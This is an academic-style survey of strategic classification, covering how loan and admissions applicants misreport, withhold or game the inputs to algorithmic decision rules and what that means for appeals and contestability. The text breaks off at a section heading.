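# Strategic manipulation of algorithmic decisions by applicants, and what it means for appeals

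## Applicants, decision rules and ways to challenge a refusal

Banks, welfare agencies, universities and employers use formulas or statistical models to help decide many applications. Such a decision rule turns recorded facts about the applicant, called her features, into an approval or a refusal. Applicants who know or guess how the rule works can adjust what goes into it. Computer scientists call the study of this contest between applicant and decision maker strategic classification. A separate literature in law and philosophy covers what explanation an applicant should get after a refusal and how she can have a mistaken decision reversed. An applicant who had a reason to misrepresent facts in her application has the same reason to do so in her appeal, but most proposals for contesting algorithmic decisions assume that the appeal is honest.

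Marta, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan to buy a car. The bank's model puts the probability that she will repay at 0.76, and the bank lends only above 0.80, so it refuses her. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, use much the same case to explain why one refusal can do so much damage: without the loan the applicant can't buy the car, so she can't get to a better-paid job or carry out the plans that depended on the wages.

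The bank wants to lend to people who will repay and to refuse those who will not. Marta wants the loan just as much whether the model's estimate of 0.76 is too low, fair or too high. Models of strategic behaviour start from this conflict. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020), for example, assumes that every applicant prefers acceptance, whatever the right decision about her would be, and that she will leave out any fact if doing so gets her accepted.

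### What an applicant can change

Marta's crudest option is to misreport her income, writing 2,900 euros a month when she earns 2,400. She can also withhold information. If the form has an optional question about debts to private lenders, she can leave it blank, and the bank cannot tell her from an applicant who has no such debts.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues found the same difficulty in American college admissions, where applicants submit a score from at least one of two standard tests, the SAT and the ACT. An applicant who took both and did badly on one can leave out the bad score, and her file then looks the same as one from someone who took only one test. A college that admits everyone with a high ACT score and no SAT score will also admit those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they will hide the low one. The tactic depends on some honest applicants having only one score.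 If every honest applicant had both, the college could force everyone to disclose both by rejecting incomplete files.

An applicant who games the rule still fills in the form truthfully and completely. Suppose the bank's model gives a higher score for a healthy savings balance. Marta borrows 3,000 euros from her brother for a month, applies, and then pays him back. The balance was real when she applied, but she is no more able to repay the bank than before. If she instead pays off a store card from her wages, she has more left each month for the instalments. That is improvement, because it raises both her score and the chance that she will repay. Manipulation means any change to the rule's inputs that leaves the applicant no better qualified, so it covers misreporting, withholding and gaming, but not improvement.

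*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by their causal effects. An applicant improves if her response to the rule causes a better true outcome, and games the rule if her response changes the prediction but not the true outcome. In the paper's example, a software company favours job candidates who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, a candidate who contributes more in order to get hired has improved. If good engineers simply happen to contribute more, the same candidate doing the same work has gamed the filter. An employer or a bank therefore cannot always tell gaming from improvement by looking at what the applicant did. The paper proves that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. It also points out that calling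 something gaming usually expresses a moral judgement from the perspective of whoever runs the system, and that an applicant who thinks the system is unjust may judge the same behaviour differently.

### Recourse and contestation

Once the bank has refused her, Marta can accept the decision, change something, for example by clearing the store card, and apply again. This is called recourse, which *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defined as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs she can act on, such as income, as opposed to age or marital status. Or she can argue that the decision was wrong when the bank made it, for example by writing that the bank has her income wrong, and ask for its reversal. This is contestation, and an appeal is one act of it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" more broadly, for any dependable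 way of getting unfavourable decisions reversed, but later writers have mostly kept to the narrower sense.

Recourse is often an honest route, but software for recourse advice usually searches for the easiest change that would flip the model's output, without considering whether the change makes the applicant a better risk. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid partly by their symptoms. A visitor can get in by taking cough drops, which change the prediction but do nothing to the infection. A decision maker that guarantees to honour such advice commits itself to wrong decisions. Without a guarantee, applicants may put effort into a change that no longer helps them under the next version of the model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) repeats the criticism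 of existing methods.

A refused applicant in a public German dataset of 1,000 loan cases shows how much the two routes can differ. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) trained a model on the data and looked for the smallest single change that would have reversed each refusal. This applicant had asked for 1,344, and the model would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. The advice is usable as recourse, but following it is also gaming, because asking for 38 more doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

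The explanation is a weak basis for contesting the refusal. It seems absurd that a larger request should succeed where a smaller one fails, so the model is probably wrong somewhere in that region, but the mistake could just as well be the approval at 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about two other common kinds of explanation, LIME (which estimates how strongly each feature pushes the prediction near the applicant's case) and Anchors (which finds conditions that are enough to fix the decision). The German case is only an illustration, because they let the model overfit on purpose. Its accuracy was 68%, while approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time, the share of applicants in the data who were good risks.

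### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision maker's own aims to judge whether a reason is good enough to overturn a refusal. They set aside objections to those aims and complaints of discrimination, though these can also be good reasons to contest a decision.

A decision is *normatively correct*, in their terms, if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about. The bank's decision is normatively correct if it approves Marta when she will repay or refuses her when she will not, but nobody knows which is true when the bank decides. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what her features justify. Let x be her true features, p(x) the true probability of repayment among people with those features, and τ the threshold that sets how much risk of error the bank will accept. The epistemically correct decision is to approve exactly when p(x) >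 τ. If the bank refuses a person with poor prospects who later wins the lottery and would have repaid, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, and no evidence available at the time could have exposed the error.

The bank approves an applicant when q(x′) > τ, where q is a model's estimate of p and x′ is the set of recorded features, which may differ from x. Marta's estimate is 0.76 and the threshold is 0.80, so the bank refuses her. The decision could be reversed on three grounds: the recorded features may be false, they may omit something important, or the model's estimate may be off.

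**Incorrect feature values.** Marta writes to the bank that her income is 2,900 euros, not 2,400, and that it used an old payslip. Suppose the model returns 0.84 for the higher figure. According to a theorem by Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is epistemically correct, the individual "can prove" her true values, and those values would flip the decision. The condition about proof is odd because the derivation never uses it. A refusal based on a false income is epistemically incorrect whether or not anyone can show it. The bank needs proof to act on such an error, but the theorem does not specify what would count as proof. Some errors are easier to establish than others. If the credit file contains duplicate entries, or the bank has picked up a court judgment against someone else with the same name, it can check records that Marta does not control.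 To help applicants find errors, Freiesleben and colleagues want them to see the data used and to try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

**Overruling evidence.** Here the bank's data and model are both right, but Marta has a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, and the form had no place for it. Freiesleben and colleagues compare her to a student who answers an accusation of cheating with early drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. Evidence overrules a decision if considering it together with the original features makes the opposite decision correct. The case for considering such evidence rests on an old principle that beliefs should draw on all the evidence available, backed by a theorem that, with ideal predictors, more evidence never increases errors on average. This is difficult in practice because the bank's model has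 no input for employment contracts. Marta has to explain why the contract makes repayment more likely, and someone at the bank has to decide how much weight to give it.

**Disagreement between equally good models.** A bank that trains a model makes many choices that the data don't determine, including the random number that starts the process. Different choices could produce models that perform about as well overall but disagree about individual applicants. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 65 refuse Marta while 35 approve her. If refusal is the correct decision, 35 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 65 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong, and this smaller share is the bound that Freiesleben and colleagues prove. Once the bank has drawn a model and that model has refused her, the count alone does not give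 the probability that the refusal was a mistake. It does show that the outcome depended partly on luck, which the bank will find hard to defend unless it has an independent reason to prefer the model it used.

The grounds differ in where the evidence comes from. Incorrect feature values and overruling evidence both begin with something Marta tells the bank, and the bank has only her word for it unless it can check. For disagreement between models, the bank runs the models itself, and nothing she writes in her appeal changes how many of them disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the bank to draw the comparison models at random and to build the collection independently of the applicant's features, which would keep either side from picking models to suit the case.

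### The assumption that appeals are honest

In Freiesleben and colleagues' account, the two parties' goals are aligned. People who are likely to repay try to convince the bank that they will, and people who did not cheat try to convince the school that they did not, so successful contestation improves decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings are adversarial, but leave those to future work, along with the questions of who should provide the evidence and who should mediate.

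The assumption fits some of the people a bank refuses. The bank correctly refused others, who want a reversal just as much.

Philosophers who treat contestation as adversarial have tended to worry about misconduct by the institution rather than the applicant. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) contrast recourse, a cooperative setting in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound, with contestation, in which she suspects an error and the institution may prefer that she not find it. They worry that a bank will hide its mistakes or choose explanations that suit it. But their distinction between evidence that is enough to start a review and evidence that is enough to overturn a decision is also useful for analysing dishonest appeals. They define contestability by the first, lower standard. A lie that meets only this standard makes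 the bank carry out a review, while a lie that meets the higher standard leads it to make a bad loan.

The same gap appears outside academic philosophy. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions but doesn't specify what contesting involves. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what people take it to mean, using responses to the Australian government's 2019 request for comments on draft ethical principles for AI, which included contestability. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that touched on appeals or redress. Submitters disagreed about whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a means to fairness and accountability. They broadly agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision makers, and most pictured it as the usual process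 for challenging human decisions, with internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court, and a person doing the reviewing.

Lyons and colleagues do not report dishonest appeals as a theme in the submissions. The closest concern came from a group at the University of New South Wales, which worried that the volume of appeals, a "flurry of objections", might clog the process. National Australia Bank, which as a lender has an obvious interest in dishonest appeals, instead raised the problem that human reviewers may be biased and inconsistent. The absence of the theme is weak evidence that people are unconcerned about dishonest appeals, because the submissions came mostly from academics and companies, do not represent the public, and responded to a consultation on AI ethics, where fraud by applicants was not an obvious topic.

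Each ground for reversal is less reliable if the applicant may be lying. Marta's letter about her income reads the same whether she has had a pay rise or invented one, so the bank can rely on a claim of incorrect data only as far as it can check it. With overruling evidence, the bank has to judge whether the contract is genuine and whether Marta has left something out, since she could send the contract but withhold a letter about a new debt. Disagreement between models can also be affected by a lie, because the theorem behind it assumes that the recorded features are true, and some of them came from Marta's original form. If she earned 2,000 euros but wrote 2,400, she may have turned a clear refusal into a borderline one, and the models would then be disagreeing about someone with a higher income than hers.

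## How applicants respond to a rule they know: the game-theoretic model

The number of books in a family's home predicts how well the children do at school, so a school might want to use it in admissions. Parents who heard of this could buy books and leave them unread. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of how applicants respond to a decision rule they know. Most later theory starts from this model.

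### The game

A decision maker faces a population of applicants. Each applicant has true features x, and a true standard h(x) settles whether she is qualified. Presenting features y instead of x costs her c(x, y). Both sides know the standard, the costs and how features are spread across the population. The game then has two moves:

1. The decision maker publishes a rule f and commits to it.
2. The applicant reads the rule and presents the features y that give her the highest benefit minus cost, f(y) − c(x, y).

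The decision maker can predict how applicants will respond to a rule, so it chooses the rule that will produce the most correct decisions after they respond. A decision is correct if the applicant's original features justify it. This model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds.

The applicant's best response is to present her true features if the rule would accept them. If it would not, she finds the accepted features that cost her least to adopt, and switches to them if that cost is less than approval is worth to her. She never goes further than the rule requires. Hardt and colleagues count approval as +1 and refusal as −1, so approval is worth 2. Later papers usually set its worth at 1, as does the example below.

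Brückner and Scheffer had already treated learning against an adversary as a Stackelberg game in 2011. According to Hardt and colleagues, Brückner and Scheffer defined the equilibrium on the sample and concentrated on linear rules, with costs that grow with the square of the distance moved. Hardt and colleagues define it on the whole population, so they also have to show that a rule learned from a sample will work on new applicants. Older research on spam and network intrusion assumed that whatever one side gains, the other loses. That assumption fits admissions badly, because a school and a good student both gain when the school admits her.

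### A bar raised against manipulation

Suppose a lender's applicants have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising the visible score costs 5 per unit and does not change the true score. Approval isn't worth a cost above 1, so nobody raises her visible score by more than 0.2.

If the lender ignores manipulation and sets the threshold at 0.5, everyone with a true score of at least 0.3 is approved. Applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 are unqualified, so the lender wrongly approves 20% of all applicants. Qualified applicants pass without having to manipulate their scores.

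A lender that anticipates the response sets the bar at 0.7. An applicant at 0.5 can just reach it, at a cost of 1, and nobody below 0.5 finds it worth trying. All the qualified applicants pass and nobody else does, so every decision is correct. But those between 0.5 and 0.7, who make up two fifths of the qualified, now have to manipulate to get a loan they qualify for. Their costs fall from 1 at 0.5 to 0 at 0.7, and average 0.5.

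In the model, a lender that sets the bar at 0.7 refuses nobody who is qualified, because every qualified person below the bar raises their score to reach it. Real applicants may not all do this. Suppose 30% of people report their true score whatever the bar is. The lender then refuses the honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, who are 6% of all applicants. All of them are qualified, so any appeals they make are valid. These appeals arise because the lender set the bar above the standard it cares about.

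Such an appeal doesn't fit any of the three grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. The applicant's recorded score is true, no evidence is missing, and an equally good model would treat her score the same way. The lender treated her as someone who had probably inflated her score, but she hadn't. Granting the appeal is also risky. Suppose the lender reverses every refusal where the applicant has a recorded score of at least 0.5 and says she hasn't inflated it. Someone with a true score of 0.3 can raise it to 0.5 and say the same, which in effect returns the bar to 0.5.

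### How hard it is to find the best rule

With one score, the lender only has to add 0.2 to its bar. With many features, the calculation can be easy or infeasible, depending on the applicants' costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs they call separable, where the cost of moving from x to y is the value of y minus the value of x, or zero if that is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With separable costs, whether an applicant can get approved depends only on what she starts with and on the cheapest profile that the rule accepts. The decision maker can therefore do no better than to rank applicants by how expensive their presented features are and set a single bar on that ranking. Only the bar has to be learned from past cases, and with enough cases the error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

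They proved that, for costs in general, even getting near the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a locally optimal rule, one that is the best among its near neighbours, takes more than polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

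Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The method classified more accurately than a standard one, even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimate of what a spammer loses by changing a message was somewhat wrong. The test shows that the method tolerates modelling errors, but it doesn't show that spammers respond as the model predicts, because the researchers estimated those losses themselves.

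### The cost to qualified applicants

In the game, the decision maker's payoff counts only correct decisions. At a bar of 0.7 the lender decides every case correctly, but its payoff leaves out the cost to qualified applicants of meeting that bar. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this cost the *social burden* of a rule and defines it as the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could be accepted. In the example, the social burden is zero at a bar of 0.5 and 0.2 at a bar of 0.7.

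They proved that any rule more accurate than the naive one, which sets the bar where it would be best if nobody manipulated, imposes a higher burden. As the bar rises from that level, accuracy improves up to a peak, the Stackelberg solution, and then falls. The burden never falls as the bar rises, so the Stackelberg solution imposes the highest burden of all the bars worth considering. The proof assumes what they call outcome-monotonic costs, meaning that looking like a better risk costs an applicant something, looking better still costs more, and looking like a worse risk costs nothing.

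Choosing a point between the two ends means deciding whose losses matter. An aid agency deciding whom to help after a flood should not set a bar that people in need must spend heavily to clear, but it also can't let much of its aid go to people who gamed the rule, so Milli and colleagues recommend something in between. They also suggest raising a bar gradually, since applicants take time to learn how a new rule works. As an example of such learning, they cite self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chats on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

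The lender's power to commit to a bar increases the burden. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and Milli and colleagues show that these equilibria form a range of bars that ends at the Stackelberg solution. In the example, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.7. At 0.6, the people who have moved up to the bar have true scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so the lender has no reason to start refusing them. The burden at 0.6 is 0.05, a quarter of the burden at 0.7, and the lender wrongly approves 10% of applicants.

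### Groups that pay different prices

Manipulation is easier for some applicants than for others. Families with money can buy test preparation and pay for a second or third attempt. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same spread of true scores as the first, but raising a score costs its members 10 per unit instead of 5. They can raise their scores by at most 0.1, so a bar of 0.7 shuts out those with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6, although they are qualified.

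| Bar | Group paying 5 per unit: errors | Burden | Group paying 10 per unit: errors | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% wrongly approved | 0 | 10% wrongly approved | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% wrongly approved | 0.05 | none | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 5% wrongly approved | 0.11 | 5% wrongly refused | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | none | 0.20 | 10% wrongly refused | 0.40 |

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies this situation for a decision maker that has to use one rule for everyone, as anti-discrimination law often requires. Here, a bar of 0.7 would sort one group perfectly, and a bar of 0.6 would sort the other. However the decision maker weighs the two kinds of error, its best single bar lies between these values. With any bar in that range, the only errors are approvals of unqualified people in the group that can manipulate at low cost and refusals of qualified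 people in the other group. If the groups are equally large and the lender minds both kinds of error equally, every bar from 0.6 to 0.7 is equally accurate, with 5% of all decisions wrong, so the lender can choose which group bears the errors. When costs are not linear, the lender may no longer be indifferent between these bars. In a population like this one, it prefers the lower bar if each further increase in score costs less than the last, and the higher bar if each costs more.

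Valid appeals therefore come mainly from the group that finds manipulation harder. A lender that looked only at successful appeals would see that group over-represented and might mistakenly conclude that the data about the group was faulty.

Hu and colleagues found that subsidies, such as free test preparation for poorer students, can leave both groups worse off. This happens in the example if the lender dislikes wrong refusals more than wrong approvals and so starts with a bar of 0.6. When the lender pays half the manipulation costs of the disadvantaged group, that group's price falls to 5. Both groups can then raise their scores by the same amount, and the lender moves the bar to 0.7, where it makes no mistakes. In the subsidised group, the same people get loans as before, but someone with a true score of 0.55 now pays 0.75 to pass instead of 0.50, and someone at 0.65, who used to pass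 for nothing, pays 0.25. The other group loses approvals and also pays more. Only the lender gains, provided that the wrong approvals it avoids would have cost it more than the subsidy.

Milli and colleagues proved that two groups can face unequal burdens even when raising a score is equally hard for both. If the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores, they bear a larger burden, and the gap widens as the required score rises. They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores, in which Black borrowers who repaid their debts had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming that every extra point is equally hard to gain, the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers grew steadily with the required score, and it grew faster when points were harder to gain. The scores and repayments are real, but the difficulty of gaining a point is assumed, and nobody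 observed what borrowers did to raise their scores.

A decision maker may be able to reduce these effects by adjusting its objective. In a numerical illustration in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), changing the weights in that objective reduced both manipulation and unfairness with only a slight loss of utility. The parameters were chosen for the illustration, so it shows that this result is possible but not how often it can be achieved.

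### When manipulation blurs the signal

If manipulation costs every applicant the same amount, it wastes money, but the lender with a cutoff of 0.7 still sorts everyone correctly. Scores become less informative when applicants differ in how easily they can manipulate them and the decision maker can't see those differences, because a high score may then come from either a good risk or a skilled manipulator.

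Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model each applicant with two traits. Her natural action η, which the decision maker wants to know, is the score she would have if nothing depended on it. Her gaming ability γ is how strongly she responds to incentives. The decision maker gives her an allocation, such as a credit limit, equal to βx + β₀. Here x is her visible score, given by x = η + mβγ, where m is the general ease of manipulation. Applicants therefore inflate their scores more when the rule gives the score a larger weight β.

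A naive decision maker estimates the relation between scores and true quality before anyone has a reason to manipulate, and sets the weight β at, for example, 1. People then manipulate their scores, which weakens the relation. The decision maker re-estimates it and lowers β, and people respond again. The process may settle at 0.7, where the data produced under that weight justify keeping it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision maker should go lower still, for example to 0.6. At 0.6 people manipulate less, so the scores become more informative, and an analyst using the new data would recommend a weight of about 0.75. The decision maker has to resist that recommendation, since following it would bring the manipulation back.

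When natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the average squared error, in units of the variance of η, is (1 − β)² + kβ⁴. The first term is the loss from using too little of the score, and the second is the loss from manipulation. The second rises steeply because a higher β leads applicants to inflate their scores more and also passes more of that inflation on to the allocation. If the process settles at β = 0.7, k must be about 0.87. The error is then 0.87 for the naive rule (β = 1), 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from taking manipulation into account at all, and committing to underuse the data adds a little more.

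A bank in a competitive market can't easily make this commitment, because rivals that use the data fully will take its better customers. In that case, Frankel and Kartik interpret their result as an argument for government intervention. An appeals procedure could also undermine the commitment. An applicant with a high score could show from the bank's own records that people with scores like hers deserve better terms than the bank's rule gives them. She would be right, but if the bank granted every appeal made on these grounds, it would be back at 0.7.

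*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as people gain more from a high score, the score reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. Showing the score to more observers can have the same effect. For example, if landlords and employers start to check credit scores, people have more reason to inflate them, and lenders may learn less from them.

### Randomised rules

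A sharp cutoff gives people just below it a strong reason to manipulate, because a tiny increase in score turns certain refusal into certain approval. A lottery can remove that reason. Frankel and Kartik cite a 2019 paper by Braverman and Garg, who argue that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the burden of manipulation.

Suppose the lender in the example refuses everyone below 0.4, approves everyone from 0.6, and between those values approves people with a probability that rises evenly from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 to the visible score then raises the probability of approval by at most 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. It also costs 0.5, so nobody gains by manipulating. The lender wrongly approves 2.5% of applicants by luck and wrongly refuses another 2.5%. For the mixed population of the last example, the total error is the same as with any fixed bar between 0.6 and 0.7,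 but nobody bears the cost of manipulating and both groups are treated the same.

This lottery amounts to drawing a bar at random between 0.4 and 0.6. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a randomised threshold rule in this way, as a probability distribution over possible bars. The result depends on when applicants learn which bar was drawn. If they learn it before responding, they treat it like any fixed bar, and on average the lender wrongly approves 20% of applicants from the group that pays 5 per unit, no better than with a fixed bar of 0.5.

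*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) focuses on this less favourable case, where the decision maker reveals the drawn rule before the applicant responds. Applicants arrive one after another, and the decision maker learns from its mistakes. When a perfect rule exists and applicants don't respond strategically, randomising is known not to reduce the guaranteed maximum number of mistakes. For strategic applicants, earlier lower bounds on mistakes covered only non-random rules, so they left open whether randomising helps.

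A lottery also changes who has reason to appeal. An honest applicant with a score of 0.55 has a 25% chance of refusal, even though she is qualified and nothing in her file counts against her. The lender could only tell her that she was unlucky. If the lender then approved everyone at 0.5 or above who appealed, applicants would count on the appeal and treat 0.5 as the real threshold.

### Rules that reward improvement

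So far, every change of features has been a waste from the decision maker's point of view, but a decision maker might also design a rule to encourage improvement. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this is possible. In its model, an applicant divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees and scores only the resulting features.

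Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to the student's underlying performance on the test and 2 on the homework. Cheating adds 3 on the test alone, and copying answers from the internet adds 3 on the homework alone. The student would cheat if the grade depended only on the test, and copy if it depended only on the homework. But a teacher who weights the two correctly can get him to put all his effort into studying. With equal weights and constant returns, for instance, a unit of effort earns 4 if spent studying and 3 if spent cheating or copying.

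Whether a grading scheme can make the student study depends on whether the student can get the same results with less effort in other ways. One unit of studying gives the same test result as 2/3 of a unit of cheating and the same homework result as 2/3 of a unit of copying. Replacing it would take 4/3 units, so studying takes less effort. If cheating and copying each added 5 per unit instead of 3, the replacement would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units, and no grading scheme that rewards better results could make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this comparison determines in general whether any reasonable rule can produce the desired effort, and that if one can, a weighted sum of the features can too.

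For a lender, this suggests looking for actions that improve several features at once. Clearing Marta's store card, for example, raises her monthly surplus and lowers her debts, while her brother's money improves only her savings balance. A rule can also encourage behavior nobody wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a risk score used in child welfare that counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps and public housing. Virginia Eubanks has argued that the score could lead families to avoid help they need for fear of looking dangerous.

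The teacher in the example knows what studying does. As noted earlier, Miller and colleagues proved that rewarding improvement requires this kind of causal knowledge, and they argue that getting it is the hard part. They cite evidence that rewarding punctual employees doesn't raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would. Avoiding features that are only symptoms of quality isn't enough either, because a rule that uses only a symptom can still encourage improvement if people find it easier to change the symptom together with its cause than to change the symptom alone. The results on social burden face the same difficulty, since specifying costs that rise with a person's true prospects requires knowing which features affect those prospects.

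Recent work has relaxed the model's assumptions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) moves from continuous scores to pass-or-fail decisions, with more general costs and applicants who may not fully understand the rule. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the original assumption that an applicant's true quality stays the same whatever she changes. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) examines long-run effects when people can both game and improve. It restates the basic limit from earlier research that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving yields more relative to its cost than every way of gaming.

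Repeated decisions can loosen that limit, because a real improvement may last. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), applicants face a series of decisions that can promote or relegate them between levels. Improvement costs c⁺ per unit and gaming costs c⁻. In a single round, nobody improves if c⁺ is larger than c⁻. Over many rounds, a forward-looking applicant who keeps part of what she gained treats the cost of improvement as only (1 − βγ)c⁺. Here β is the weight she gives the future and γ is the share of the gain that lasts, both below 1 (and unrelated to Frankel and Kartik's β and γ). If improvement costs 8 and gaming 5, a single decision will always produce gaming. With βγ = 0.5, the long-run cost of improvement drops to 4, and a well-designed sequence of decisions can encourage it. With βγ = 0.2, the cost is 6.4, which is still more than gaming, so no design can. A lender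 that makes one large loan to each customer is close to the single-round case, while one that starts with a small credit limit and raises it has more opportunity to encourage improvement.

### What the results depend on

The basic model assumes that applicants know the rule fully. Most people who apply for a loan know roughly what helps but not where the cutoff is. They can't aim just above it, so some qualified people fall short because they lack this information, and they too have valid appeals.

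The decision maker has to know how much manipulation costs applicants. The lender sets its bar at 0.7 if it believes the cost is 5 per unit of score. If the cost is really 10, that bar wrongly refuses 10% of all applicants. If it is really 4, applicants can raise their scores by 0.25, and the lender accepts unqualified people who make up 5% of all applicants.

The assumption of full rationality matters most for the shape of the model's results. In the example, every applicant who needs to manipulate does so exactly as far as necessary, so with a bar of 0.7, nobody shows a score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a fifth of the population shows a score of exactly 0.7. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, object that perfectly informed, rational agents produce sudden jumps in the overall response to a rule that often don't appear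 in data.

The recommended bar can also jump. Suppose again that some applicants always report honestly. If 30% are honest, a bar of 0.7 gets 6% of decisions wrong and a bar of 0.5 gets 14% wrong, so the lender should choose 0.7. If 60% are honest, the errors are 12% and 8%, so it should choose 0.5. The best bar switches from 0.7 to 0.5 when the honest share passes one half, without taking any value in between, so a lender that misjudges that share can end up at the wrong extreme. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a different model of the applicant, under which the best rule imposes a lower social burden. Experiments can test whether real people manipulate as readily as the standard model assumes.

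The lender in the basic game never checks anything. It can only accept or reject a score of 0.7, so its only defence against manipulation is to raise the bar for everyone. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the lever as audit risk, the chance that someone will check the claim. If the penalty for a false score is large enough, even occasional checks could make manipulation unattractive at a bar of 0.5, and the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 would get their loans without manipulating or appealing.

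## What disclosure and explanations let applicants do

An applicant can game a decision rule only if she has some idea what it is, so many decision makers keep their rules secret to prevent manipulation. The IRS, the American tax authority, uses a scoring formula to choose which returns to audit, and it tells taxpayers neither the formula nor their scores. When the Consumers Union tried to get several insurers' scoring models, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) describe both cases and argue that decision makers overstate the danger of gaming.

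### Three tests for secrecy

A company can't observe how well a job candidate will program next year, so it has to use a proxy, a recorded feature that tends to go with good programming. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the risk of disclosing a proxy depends on how closely it tracks the quality it stands in for, how easily candidates can alter it, and whether altering it leads to wrong decisions.

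Suppose the company favours candidates who subscribe to leading computer magazines. Subscriptions track skill only loosely, they cost little, and taking one out doesn't make someone a better programmer. If candidates learn of the rule, the company will interview the wrong people. Now suppose it looks at grades in software engineering courses instead. If grades are a sound proxy, a candidate who works for better ones also learns to program, so the company gains by announcing the rule. A candidate could invent her grades, but the company can check them against a transcript from the university.

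In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student can get good grades without learning the material by cheating on the test or copying the homework, but Cofone and Strandburg think that faking the record is the only way. The transcript would confirm this student's grades, and the company would still be wrong about what he had learned.

Judging manipulation by its effect on decisions is awkward because a lie can make a decision better. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a parole board cares about violent crime but uses a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner hides her drug addiction, the model rates her a low risk, and the board releases her. If she was never likely to be violent, her lie has corrected for the model's mistake. An appeal containing the same lie would be a false appeal, but granting it would still be correct.

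Even where full disclosure would be risky, a decision maker can disclose part of the rule. It can safely say which outcome its model predicts, because applicants can't change that choice. It can also list the features without their weights. Cofone and Strandburg expect withholding the weights to prevent most gaming, since changing the output of a complex model may take coordinated changes to many features. But applicants don't need the weights to know that a lender prefers higher incomes and smaller debts. Disclosing an obviously relevant feature adds little to what applicants know, as Cofone and Strandburg note, so hiding it does little to protect the lender.

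The argument also depends on decision makers checking what applicants report. Cofone and Strandburg treat false reporting as a minor threat because decision makers can rely on verified or third-party data. They say that nobody games the published criteria for Canadian mortgages, since applicants cannot game income, employment or liquid assets. They offer no data for this, and Marta raised her liquid assets by borrowing 3,000 euros from her brother for a month. If a lender doesn't verify income, an applicant can lie about it whether or not the formula is public.

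Cofone and Strandburg's argument about motives is more convincing. Weak proxies are the easiest to game and the hardest to defend in public, so a firm that relies on them has the most to gain from secrecy and can cite a real risk of gaming to justify it, even though it could look for a better proxy instead. Their analysis relies on hypothetical cases, whereas a later field experiment in Kenya measured how much a decision maker loses by being transparent.

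### When applicants have to guess

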